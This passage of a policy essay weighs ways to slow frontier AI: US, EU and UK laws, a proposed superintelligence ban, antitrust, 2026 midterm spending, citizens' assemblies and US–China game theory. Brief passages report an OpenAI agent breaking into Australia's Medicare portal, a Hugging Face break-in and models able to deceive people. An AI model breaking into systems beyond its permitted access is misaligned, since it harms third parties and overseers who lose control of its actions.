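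New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote as a state legislator, takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the part of the bill that could have directly delayed a model's release.

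The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules on using AI in recruitment.

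A developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval to release a model in Europe. But the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it has much less influence over what companies do with unreleased models in California.

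Britain has debated a narrower law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models, and the government repeated the plan that July. Supporters want to make the UK AI Security Institute's voluntary testing mandatory. Opponents fear that the law would drive investment away while the United States left companies free of such rules. By December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill and was giving priority to an international compact.

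### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strongest proposal in Congress is the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which about two-thirds of likely voters supported in a Data for Progress poll. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

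A company that broke the ban or the pause would face "the corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. The office compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

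The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, which affects how much it would stop. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet the first part of this definition, since they outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many exams.

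The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to deceive humans. Today's models can already do that. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he and Sanders probably intend a narrower ban than a literal reading suggests. A regulator would need a precise test to apply the ban fairly, and the summary doesn't provide one.

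Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the bill's sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

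In March, Sanders had tried a less direct approach, proposing a moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes the moratorium as a way to pause AI development. It would limit future computing power but let companies keep training models on the chips they have, while the September bill would restrict the training itself.

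On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a bipartisan pair of representatives introduced a far less restrictive bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

The Sanders–Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control in November. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. Trump could still veto it. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, far more than a simple majority. A modest law that some Republicans support therefore has a much better chance than a ban.

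### How has the Trump administration used its power?

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that AI is a race with one winner. At the United Nations in September he added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. He also attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Trump says that the American lead is large and that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain a permanent advantage. If he is right about the permanent advantage, even a small delay could be dangerous, but this argument against slowing down is strongest when the race is close. If the American lead is as large as he says, a short slowdown would use up only part of it.

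Trump has not ruled out all regulation. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland "we can put guardrails", though he did not say which. The White House Accord, which relies on voluntary checks, fits that position. But he has treated a slowdown as an attack on the industry. Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* reports that he promised not to allow the industry's "destruction" and announced a government "AI Force". He also threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow development.

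The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, has been investigating several of the companies that signed the accord. Consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so the commission could act against a developer that publishes a safety policy and ignores it. This gives the companies' promises a little legal force, but the commission can't limit how fast they develop AI. The risk of a lawsuit might also lead developers to avoid making specific promises.

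Because of the export controls, threats and investigations, a company can't be sure whether its government will punish it for developing AI too quickly or too slowly.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its AI development on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its rivals to do so.

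On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that Altman, Musk and Hassabis entered an illegal agreement when they publicly backed Amodei's proposals. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly.

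Publicly praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, so the companies have a good defence against this lawsuit. A signed pact to delay training would be much easier to challenge in court. Companies would presumably defend it as necessary for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

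The engineers' case doesn't make every safety agreement illegal. Companies can share research on dangerous behaviour or agree on a testing method without limiting what they sell. They can also lobby together for a law, so the employees' petition to the government was legally safer than a pact would be. A joint limit on training would affect the pace most directly, but it also carries the greatest legal risk.

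In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

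His suspicion is reasonable. Companies that are already ahead could use a joint slowdown to stay ahead, and could keep charging the same price for models that improved less. Their customers and smaller competitors would have no vote on the terms. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that "private self-serving agreements" over safety could lead AI to kill everyone. His complaint is partly about legitimacy, because it concerns who makes the agreement as well as what it costs.

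But Ferguson's objection is much weaker against a law that sets the pace itself, because companies would then be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. Congress is also the only body that could fully protect a private agreement from lawsuits. Even a sympathetic president could promise only that federal officials would not sue, and subscribers could still go to court.

### Did public opinion matter in the midterms?

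The November elections were the first national test of whether voters would reward candidates for wanting to restrain the AI industry. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, called the elections a success for supporters of regulation, but thought it was unclear how much AI had affected the races for Congress.

Many successful candidates talked about data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after calling for an end to the sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the state's governorship, had called for a moratorium on building data centres. Neither policy would directly limit which AI models a company may train.

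*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. AI came last of 13 issues in Bores's September poll, but both results can be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors and still rank AI below the rest. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people in the exit poll cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which can raise a voter's electricity bill this year.

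A majority's influence on a politician depends on salience, meaning how much voters care about the issue. Suppose 70% of voters want AI regulated but only 2% would change their vote over it. A senator who opposes regulation then risks losing only a few votes, while a company with a strong interest in the issue can pay for advertising or fund a challenger. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) compares AI with gun control. Nearly 90% of Americans, including large majorities of both parties, support background checks on gun buyers, yet Congress rarely acts.

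### What did the AI industry's money buy?

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI is another major donor. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

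The safety side spent more. Gage counts $44.4 million from committees that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from those that want lighter ones. Stan uses a different tracker and gives a higher total of $79 million. By either count, the election was partly a contest between AI companies and their investors, so even a victory for regulation was not simply a public victory over the industry.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. These losses are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because cryptocurrency accounted for about $170 million of the spending and for the most expensive defeat, a $64 million effort to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

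Leading the Future's candidate also lost in the competitive general election where it spent the most. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. The swing to the Democrats explains those losses better than AI does. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports regulation, won all six of its races, but that record is less impressive than it looks because a good year for one party affects many races at once.

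### Alex Bores's campaign

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan on his record as co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Gioino puts the total outside money at over $40 million, a record for a House primary in that election cycle. Bores finished second.

Bores's defeat does not show that the industry can remove any politician who regulates it. The network that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in the district did not reject regulation. The spending may still frighten other politicians, who could decide to keep quiet about AI to avoid a fight. But Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, so it may not have had even that effect.

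In September Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a non-profit that had raised $10 million and hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027. It will work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states instead of trying to outspend Leading the Future. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, along with 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. All were Democrats. Their interest may help put AI on the agenda in 2028, but it could also make voters see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

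Bores's earlier success suggests how public opinion can affect policy even when most voters are focused on other issues. The campaign for the RAISE Act united 55 organisations with different concerns, including some that cared mainly about chatbots in schools. Legislators therefore heard from groups that would remember how they voted. But the law Hochul signed was a compromise, weaker than the bill the legislature had passed.

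### Objections to government control

Legislatures are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. Congress can move quickly in a crisis, as it did in 2008 when it passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. But Garekar thinks major AI safety legislation is unlikely until after a major incident, which could be too late. It would be better for legislators to set the aims and let a regulator update the details. The European Commission, for instance, can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

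Few legislators understand how to train a frontier model or certify an aircraft engine. For engines, they leave certification to an agency and require the manufacturer to prove that the engine is safe. They could license AI the same way, with fees from developers to pay for specialists. The agency would still struggle to match the companies' salaries, and nobody yet has a test that reliably shows an AI system is safe. Leaving the decision to the companies wouldn't remove that uncertainty, and an agency, unlike the companies, would not profit from ignoring it.

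Companies can also capture a regulator, so that it serves the industry it oversees. They supply most of the regulator's information and may later hire its staff. Leading developers could then push for rules that only they can afford to follow. California and New York reduce this danger by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties. A legislature could also make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry and publish records of their meetings with companies. None of these measures is certain to work. A captured regulator might be little better than self-regulation, and worse if it kept safer competitors out of the market.

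The most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power to block AI models. A president might hold up a company's product because its chief executive had criticised him, or approve a dangerous one because its owner had donated to his campaign. A law can limit the grounds for blocking a model, require written reasons and let the company appeal to a court.

How a law divides power matters as much as how strict it is. The Sanders–Casar bill would put a cabinet-level agency in charge, and the president would choose its head and could normally dismiss them. The bill's pause would end once the agency had set up rules and a review process. A president could therefore end the pause quickly by appointing someone to write weak rules, or extend it for years by delaying the rules. Congress could prevent some of this by writing minimum safety standards and a deadline into the law.

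## Could citizens' assemblies decide?

Supporters of citizens' assemblies want ordinary people to influence the pace of AI without relying on politicians or opinion polls. They accept part of an old objection to popular control, that most people know too little about technical risks for their first reactions to decide policy. So they propose choosing a small group by lot and giving it enough time and information to reach a considered view.

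### Do most people have an opinion to count?

The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known version of the objection in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no settled view and picked an answer because an interviewer wanted one.

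A simple model shows how few firm opinions that could mean. If a share *s* of people always give the same answer and everyone else guesses between two options, the share taking the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

For this to equal 13/20, *s* must be 0.3, so 70% of people would be guessing. That is an extreme reading, because some people sincerely change their minds. The political scientist Christopher Achen also argued in 1975 that people with steady views can give different answers to the same question if it is vague.

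Pew's stable national totals on AI don't refute Converse, because people who switch answers in opposite directions cancel out. But guessing can't explain the results on AI's speed. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight times as many people chose "too fast" as "not fast enough", whereas random answers would have split about evenly between the two.

The objection is much stronger against using polls to choose a policy. Someone can reasonably feel that AI is advancing too fast without knowing whether a limit on perplexity would help. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge particular proposals.

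### Does information change minds?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of them.

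Before the event, the median participant estimated a 40–60% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median estimate was 60–80%. The average rose less, from about 50% to 57%, because 54 of the 89 participants did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

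The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so it wasn't representative of the public. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was also one of the study's two authors.

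The result is partly a warning for anyone designing an assembly. People with different levels of knowledge arrived with similar estimates, but newcomers left with higher estimates than the experts, and their confidence rose most. The survey did not test what anyone had learned, so newcomers may have become more confident without becoming better informed.

A fairer test would use balanced material and a comparison group. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues did this with more than 500 randomly recruited American voters, who spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing national policy. Republicans became less hostile to immigration, and Democrats became less supportive of some expensive social programmes. Voters in the comparison group, who stayed at home, changed much less. The participants did not discuss AI, but the experiment suggests that people will move away from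 their own party's position when they have time to discuss an issue with opponents.

### How does an assembly work?

Organisers have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* Taiwan held one in 2024, after AI-generated advertisements impersonating Nvidia's Jensen Huang had cheated people out of millions of dollars.

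The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what Taiwan should do about the fraud, and thousands of people volunteered. Volunteers are not a cross-section of a country, so organisers usually draw the members by lottery, with a fixed number of places for each group. If a fifth of adults are over 65, for example, they draw a fifth of the members from volunteers over 65. Taiwan chose 447 people to match its population. This method corrects for the characteristics organisers count, such as age and region, but not for others, such as having a free day or a strong interest in fraud.

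Assembly members then hear evidence. Organisers normally prepare a briefing and invite experts and interested groups with different views, and the members can question them.

Next, the members deliberate in small groups. In Taiwan, members met online in 44 rooms of about ten people. Tang said on archive.tw that a member had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further, and that AI only facilitated the discussion. Software combined the rooms' proposals the same day.

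Finally, the members decide what to recommend. In Taiwan, 85% of members agreed on three measures, including one to make online platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). The legislature passed a law with support from several parties. Tang reports that advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94% by 2025. It is unclear how much the assembly contributed to that drop, since the legislature might have acted anyway.

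Fraud was also an easier subject than the pace of AI. Nearly everyone opposes it, and the members had seen the advertisements themselves. An assembly on frontier AI would have to judge the dangers of systems that companies have not yet built and weigh them against benefits that many people want.

### Landemore and Tang's assembly for humanity

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed an independent assembly that would represent humanity's diversity. They think rivals would slow down together if each could trust the others to do so. That trust requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators, who could do some of the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang say this arrangement cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

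A citizens' assembly could set the standard, question technical evaluators in public and declare whether a company had kept its promises. Its members, chosen by lot, couldn't inspect a model themselves, so they would have to rely on the evaluators, much as a jury relies on forensic scientists. The assembly's main advantage over a panel of experts is that few of its members would have a job in the industry or government to protect.

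Such a body would be harder to make credible in both Washington and Beijing. If 100 seats were allocated by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States four. American officials might not trust an assembly with such a small American share, but a larger one would make it less representative of humanity. Contradicting the government can be dangerous in China, so Americans might doubt that Chinese members had spoken freely. Companies and governments might also refuse to show 100 strangers model details that could help an attacker.

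A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described a broader plan in three tiers:

1. AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, and produce a draft within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text.

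Landemore thinks the United Nations should convene the final assembly. The resulting "global constitution" would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can violate, though doing so usually hurts their reputation.

Earlier versions of the idea differed in how much power the assembly would have. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly alongside local ones. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replace the board with one. An assembly with a board's powers could dismiss a chief executive who refused to slow down, whereas a UN assembly with no legal powers could only criticise him.

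### What have AI companies tried?

AI companies have consulted the public several times but have kept the final decision. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. The programme did have some later influence. OpenAI set up a small team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it reported changing some of its rules for models after surveying about 1,000 people around the world.

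Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a more direct experiment in 2023. About 1,000 Americans went online to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions, but they did not discuss them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. They trained one small model on this constitution and a second model on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

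Anthropic did not put that model on sale. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. But Landemore notes that a small internal team, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026.

The experiment is good evidence that people without technical training can write usable instructions for an AI system. It is weaker evidence on whether they could decide how fast AI should be developed. Researchers could train two models and compare them, but nobody can test two speeds of AI development side by side to find out which is safer.

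Meta's forums were closer to citizens' assemblies, because participants discussed the questions in small groups. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to consider harassment in virtual reality. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each had more than 1,000 participants and dealt with generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with their users. Like the other companies' consultations, they did not cover whether or when to build the next model.

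### Recent assemblies outside the companies

In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland met for an assembly on AI and produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, also surveyed 734 residents. The centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* links the project to its aims of producing independent knowledge and encouraging informed debate. The immediate result was therefore a report that no public body had to act on.

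Other assemblies and consultations have dealt with particular uses of AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes participants who wanted the law to require that private companies' involvement with health data benefit the public. In May 2026 California began asking residents online how automation affects their work, according to Tang in a conversation on archive.tw (2026). Any resident could take part, so this was an open consultation rather than an assembly chosen by lot.

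The closest existing model for Landemore and Tang's proposal is the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which deals with food and climate change. Supporters, including Brazil and Ireland, launched it in New York in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports that its discussions on food began on 17 January 2026 with 105 people.

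Campaigners want something similar for AI. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* offers five possible designs, including one in which citizens would review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. In July 2026, Connected by Data and its partners called for a citizens' track in the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In September the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing community assemblies.

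### Who sets the agenda and picks the experts?

The organisers of an assembly can influence its conclusion through the question they set. "How fast should AI advance?" allows a wider range of answers than "How can we make AI safe while staying ahead of China?"

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* shows how this could happen even with good intentions. It proposes an American council, including 100 representative citizens, that would choose three constitutions for AI models from existing drafts, some of them written by frontier companies. Experts from government and industry would compile the material for the council's three-month briefing. Members could reject a company's favourite draft, but they would have learned about AI partly from that company, and they couldn't stop the next model from being built.

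Landemore's first tier has a related weakness, because the companies' own AI models would ask the questions and summarise the answers. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Several models could check one another, but a few companies would still control them all.

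Organisers can reduce the problem by letting companies and their critics each nominate experts, and letting members call other witnesses or change the question. Members would still have to decide whom to believe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, but the mean was 16%, because some researchers gave much higher figures. An assembly that heard only from researchers near the median could reach a very different conclusion from one that heard only from Soares.

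This also complicates the usual division of labour, in which citizens choose values and experts supply facts. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. An assembly might decide, for example, to accept no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe from a new model. If the limit were for a bridge, engineers could estimate the risk and would mostly agree. AI experts might give estimates on both sides of the limit, so the members would again have to judge the experts.

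### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, so voters cannot elect or remove them as they can legislators. Defenders of assemblies say that everyone has an equal chance of selection, and that the members' conclusions indicate what the public would think if it had heard the same evidence. The first argument is weak for a global assembly, because with 100 seats for more than eight billion people, each person's chance of selection would be about one in 80 million.

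Brennan and Freiman's *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* examines the claim that lotteries represent social groups in proportion to their size. The word "tokenism" points to the difficulty that when one nurse in Lagos wins a seat, the other nurses there gain no power over AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls small deliberative bodies "lossy representations" of the public, meaning that they lose detail as a compressed photograph does.

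Even a perfectly random group of 40, the size of the Swiss assembly, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it could vote 60–40 for a measure that half the population would oppose after the same discussion. For a group of 447, the margin is under five points.

Ireland deals with the problem by putting some recommendations to a national vote. In 2018, 66% of voters approved legalising abortion, which a citizens' assembly had recommended. But in March 2024 voters rejected two constitutional changes that followed from another assembly's work, with 68% and 74% voting against, after the government had altered the wording. So an assembly's support for a policy doesn't guarantee the wider public's consent. A worldwide referendum isn't possible, but individual countries could vote on a global assembly's proposals.

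### Would a company or a state obey?

President Emmanuel Macron made an unusually strong promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate when he said he would pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government. Its 150 members met for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, states that more than 60% of them are now in policy. Yet in 2021 the members gave the government's response an average rating of 3.3 out of 10. The two figures could be consistent if the 60% includes proposals that the government weakened.

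A company or state that had not promised to act on an assembly's recommendations would find it even easier to ignore them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes research on online participation in the United States and Singapore. The research found that large numbers of people can take part without having real influence unless an institution is committed to acting on what they say.

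Landemore suggests that countries or companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips or computing power. This threat could work against a small country, but it is weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips and whose government already restricts their export. Trump has also attacked global control of AI, so he would be unlikely to defer to a global assembly.

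A national assembly could have more influence if lawmakers or companies made commitments in advance. Congress could promise to vote on its recommendations within 60 days, or a company could write a role for it into its charter. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers the "Democracy Levels" framework for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions about AI. If Congress gave an assembly binding powers, much of its authority would come from elected politicians, and a later Congress could take those powers away.

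### Is it quick enough?

Landemore would prefer to begin with in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she accepts that there may not be enough time, since this would take a few years. She proposes starting with AI-run consultations only because they are faster. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But those people were all Anthropic's users, and they did not discuss anything with each other. AI-run consultations are the fastest method, but also the least representative and the most dependent on the companies.

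A global assembly takes much longer to organise. The one about food began its discussions about 16 months after the permanent assembly's launch, while Amodei's September 2026 warning about a hijacked internet concerned the next 6 to 12 months. National assemblies can move faster when a government wants them to. Taiwan's met in March 2024, and the legislature passed the anti-fraud law that July.

No assembly could meet in time to stop a model that was already breaking into other computers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would leave emergencies to other bodies, while assemblies would set acceptable risks beforehand and review what officials did afterwards. Members could decide which test results should halt a training run and what evidence a company would need to resume it. A regulator could then apply the rule within hours. But members would have to anticipate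 the right dangers, and an assembly meeting in early 2026 might not have foreseen anything like the Hugging Face break-in.

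## Could rival states agree to limits?

A national law or assembly can control the pace of AI development only at companies within its jurisdiction. Advocates of diplomacy think that is not enough. A developer that faces a limit in California could train its next model in a country without one. If every American company slowed down, a Chinese company might overtake them and build the same dangerous systems a little later.

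The damage also crosses borders. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians have no vote on American AI law, and no treaty required anyone to warn them.

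Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home. If the two countries agreed to slow down together, that argument would lose most of its force.

### If America slows down, does China win?

"If we slow down, China wins" is a reasonable objection to a long American slowdown that China doesn't join. It rests on three assumptions: that China would carry on, that it is close enough to overtake the US, and that being second would do lasting harm. The second is hard to judge because China seems much further behind in chips than in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions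 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The objection doesn't apply to a slowdown that both countries keep to. Whether they would keep to it depends on what each could gain by cheating, as two simple models from game theory help show.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose two governments each choose whether to pace AI or to race. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how good each of the four possible outcomes is for one of them.

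| Outcome for one country | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It paces, the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival paces | 3 | 5 |

The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is similar because a shared slowdown is worth more to each country than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it.

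How much trust would a country need? If the rival paces with probability *q*, pacing is worth 4*q* on average. Racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pacing is better when

4*q* > 2 + *q*, which means *q* > 2/3

A government that puts the chance at 60% will therefore race, even if both governments would rather pace.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5. If *q* is the probability that the rival paces, racing is worth 2 + 3*q* on average, which is always more than the 4*q* from pacing, because *q* can't be greater than 1. Trust doesn't help, since even a government that is certain its rival will pace does best by cheating.

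Inspections can change that. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat, after which both countries race and get 2. Cheating on a rival that is pacing is then worth

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*

This falls below 4, the reward for pacing, once *d* is greater than one third, so inspectors who miss more than half of all cheating could still deter it.

Catching one third of cheating is enough only if a government is sure its rival is pacing. Otherwise, it must also consider the risk of being cheated. Inspections reduce that risk, because a country that catches its rival cheating can start racing and get 2 instead of 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival paces and *d* is the probability that inspectors catch cheating, pacing is worth 4*q* + 2*d*(1 − *q*) and racing is worth (5 − 3*d*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Better inspections therefore allow a government to pace with much less trust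 in its rival. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the government must think its rival at least two-thirds likely to pace, but if they catch 80%, about 22% is enough.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. The calculation assumes that a state that cheats gains nothing before it is caught, which would be false if inspectors found a secret project only after it had finished.

### Which model fits?

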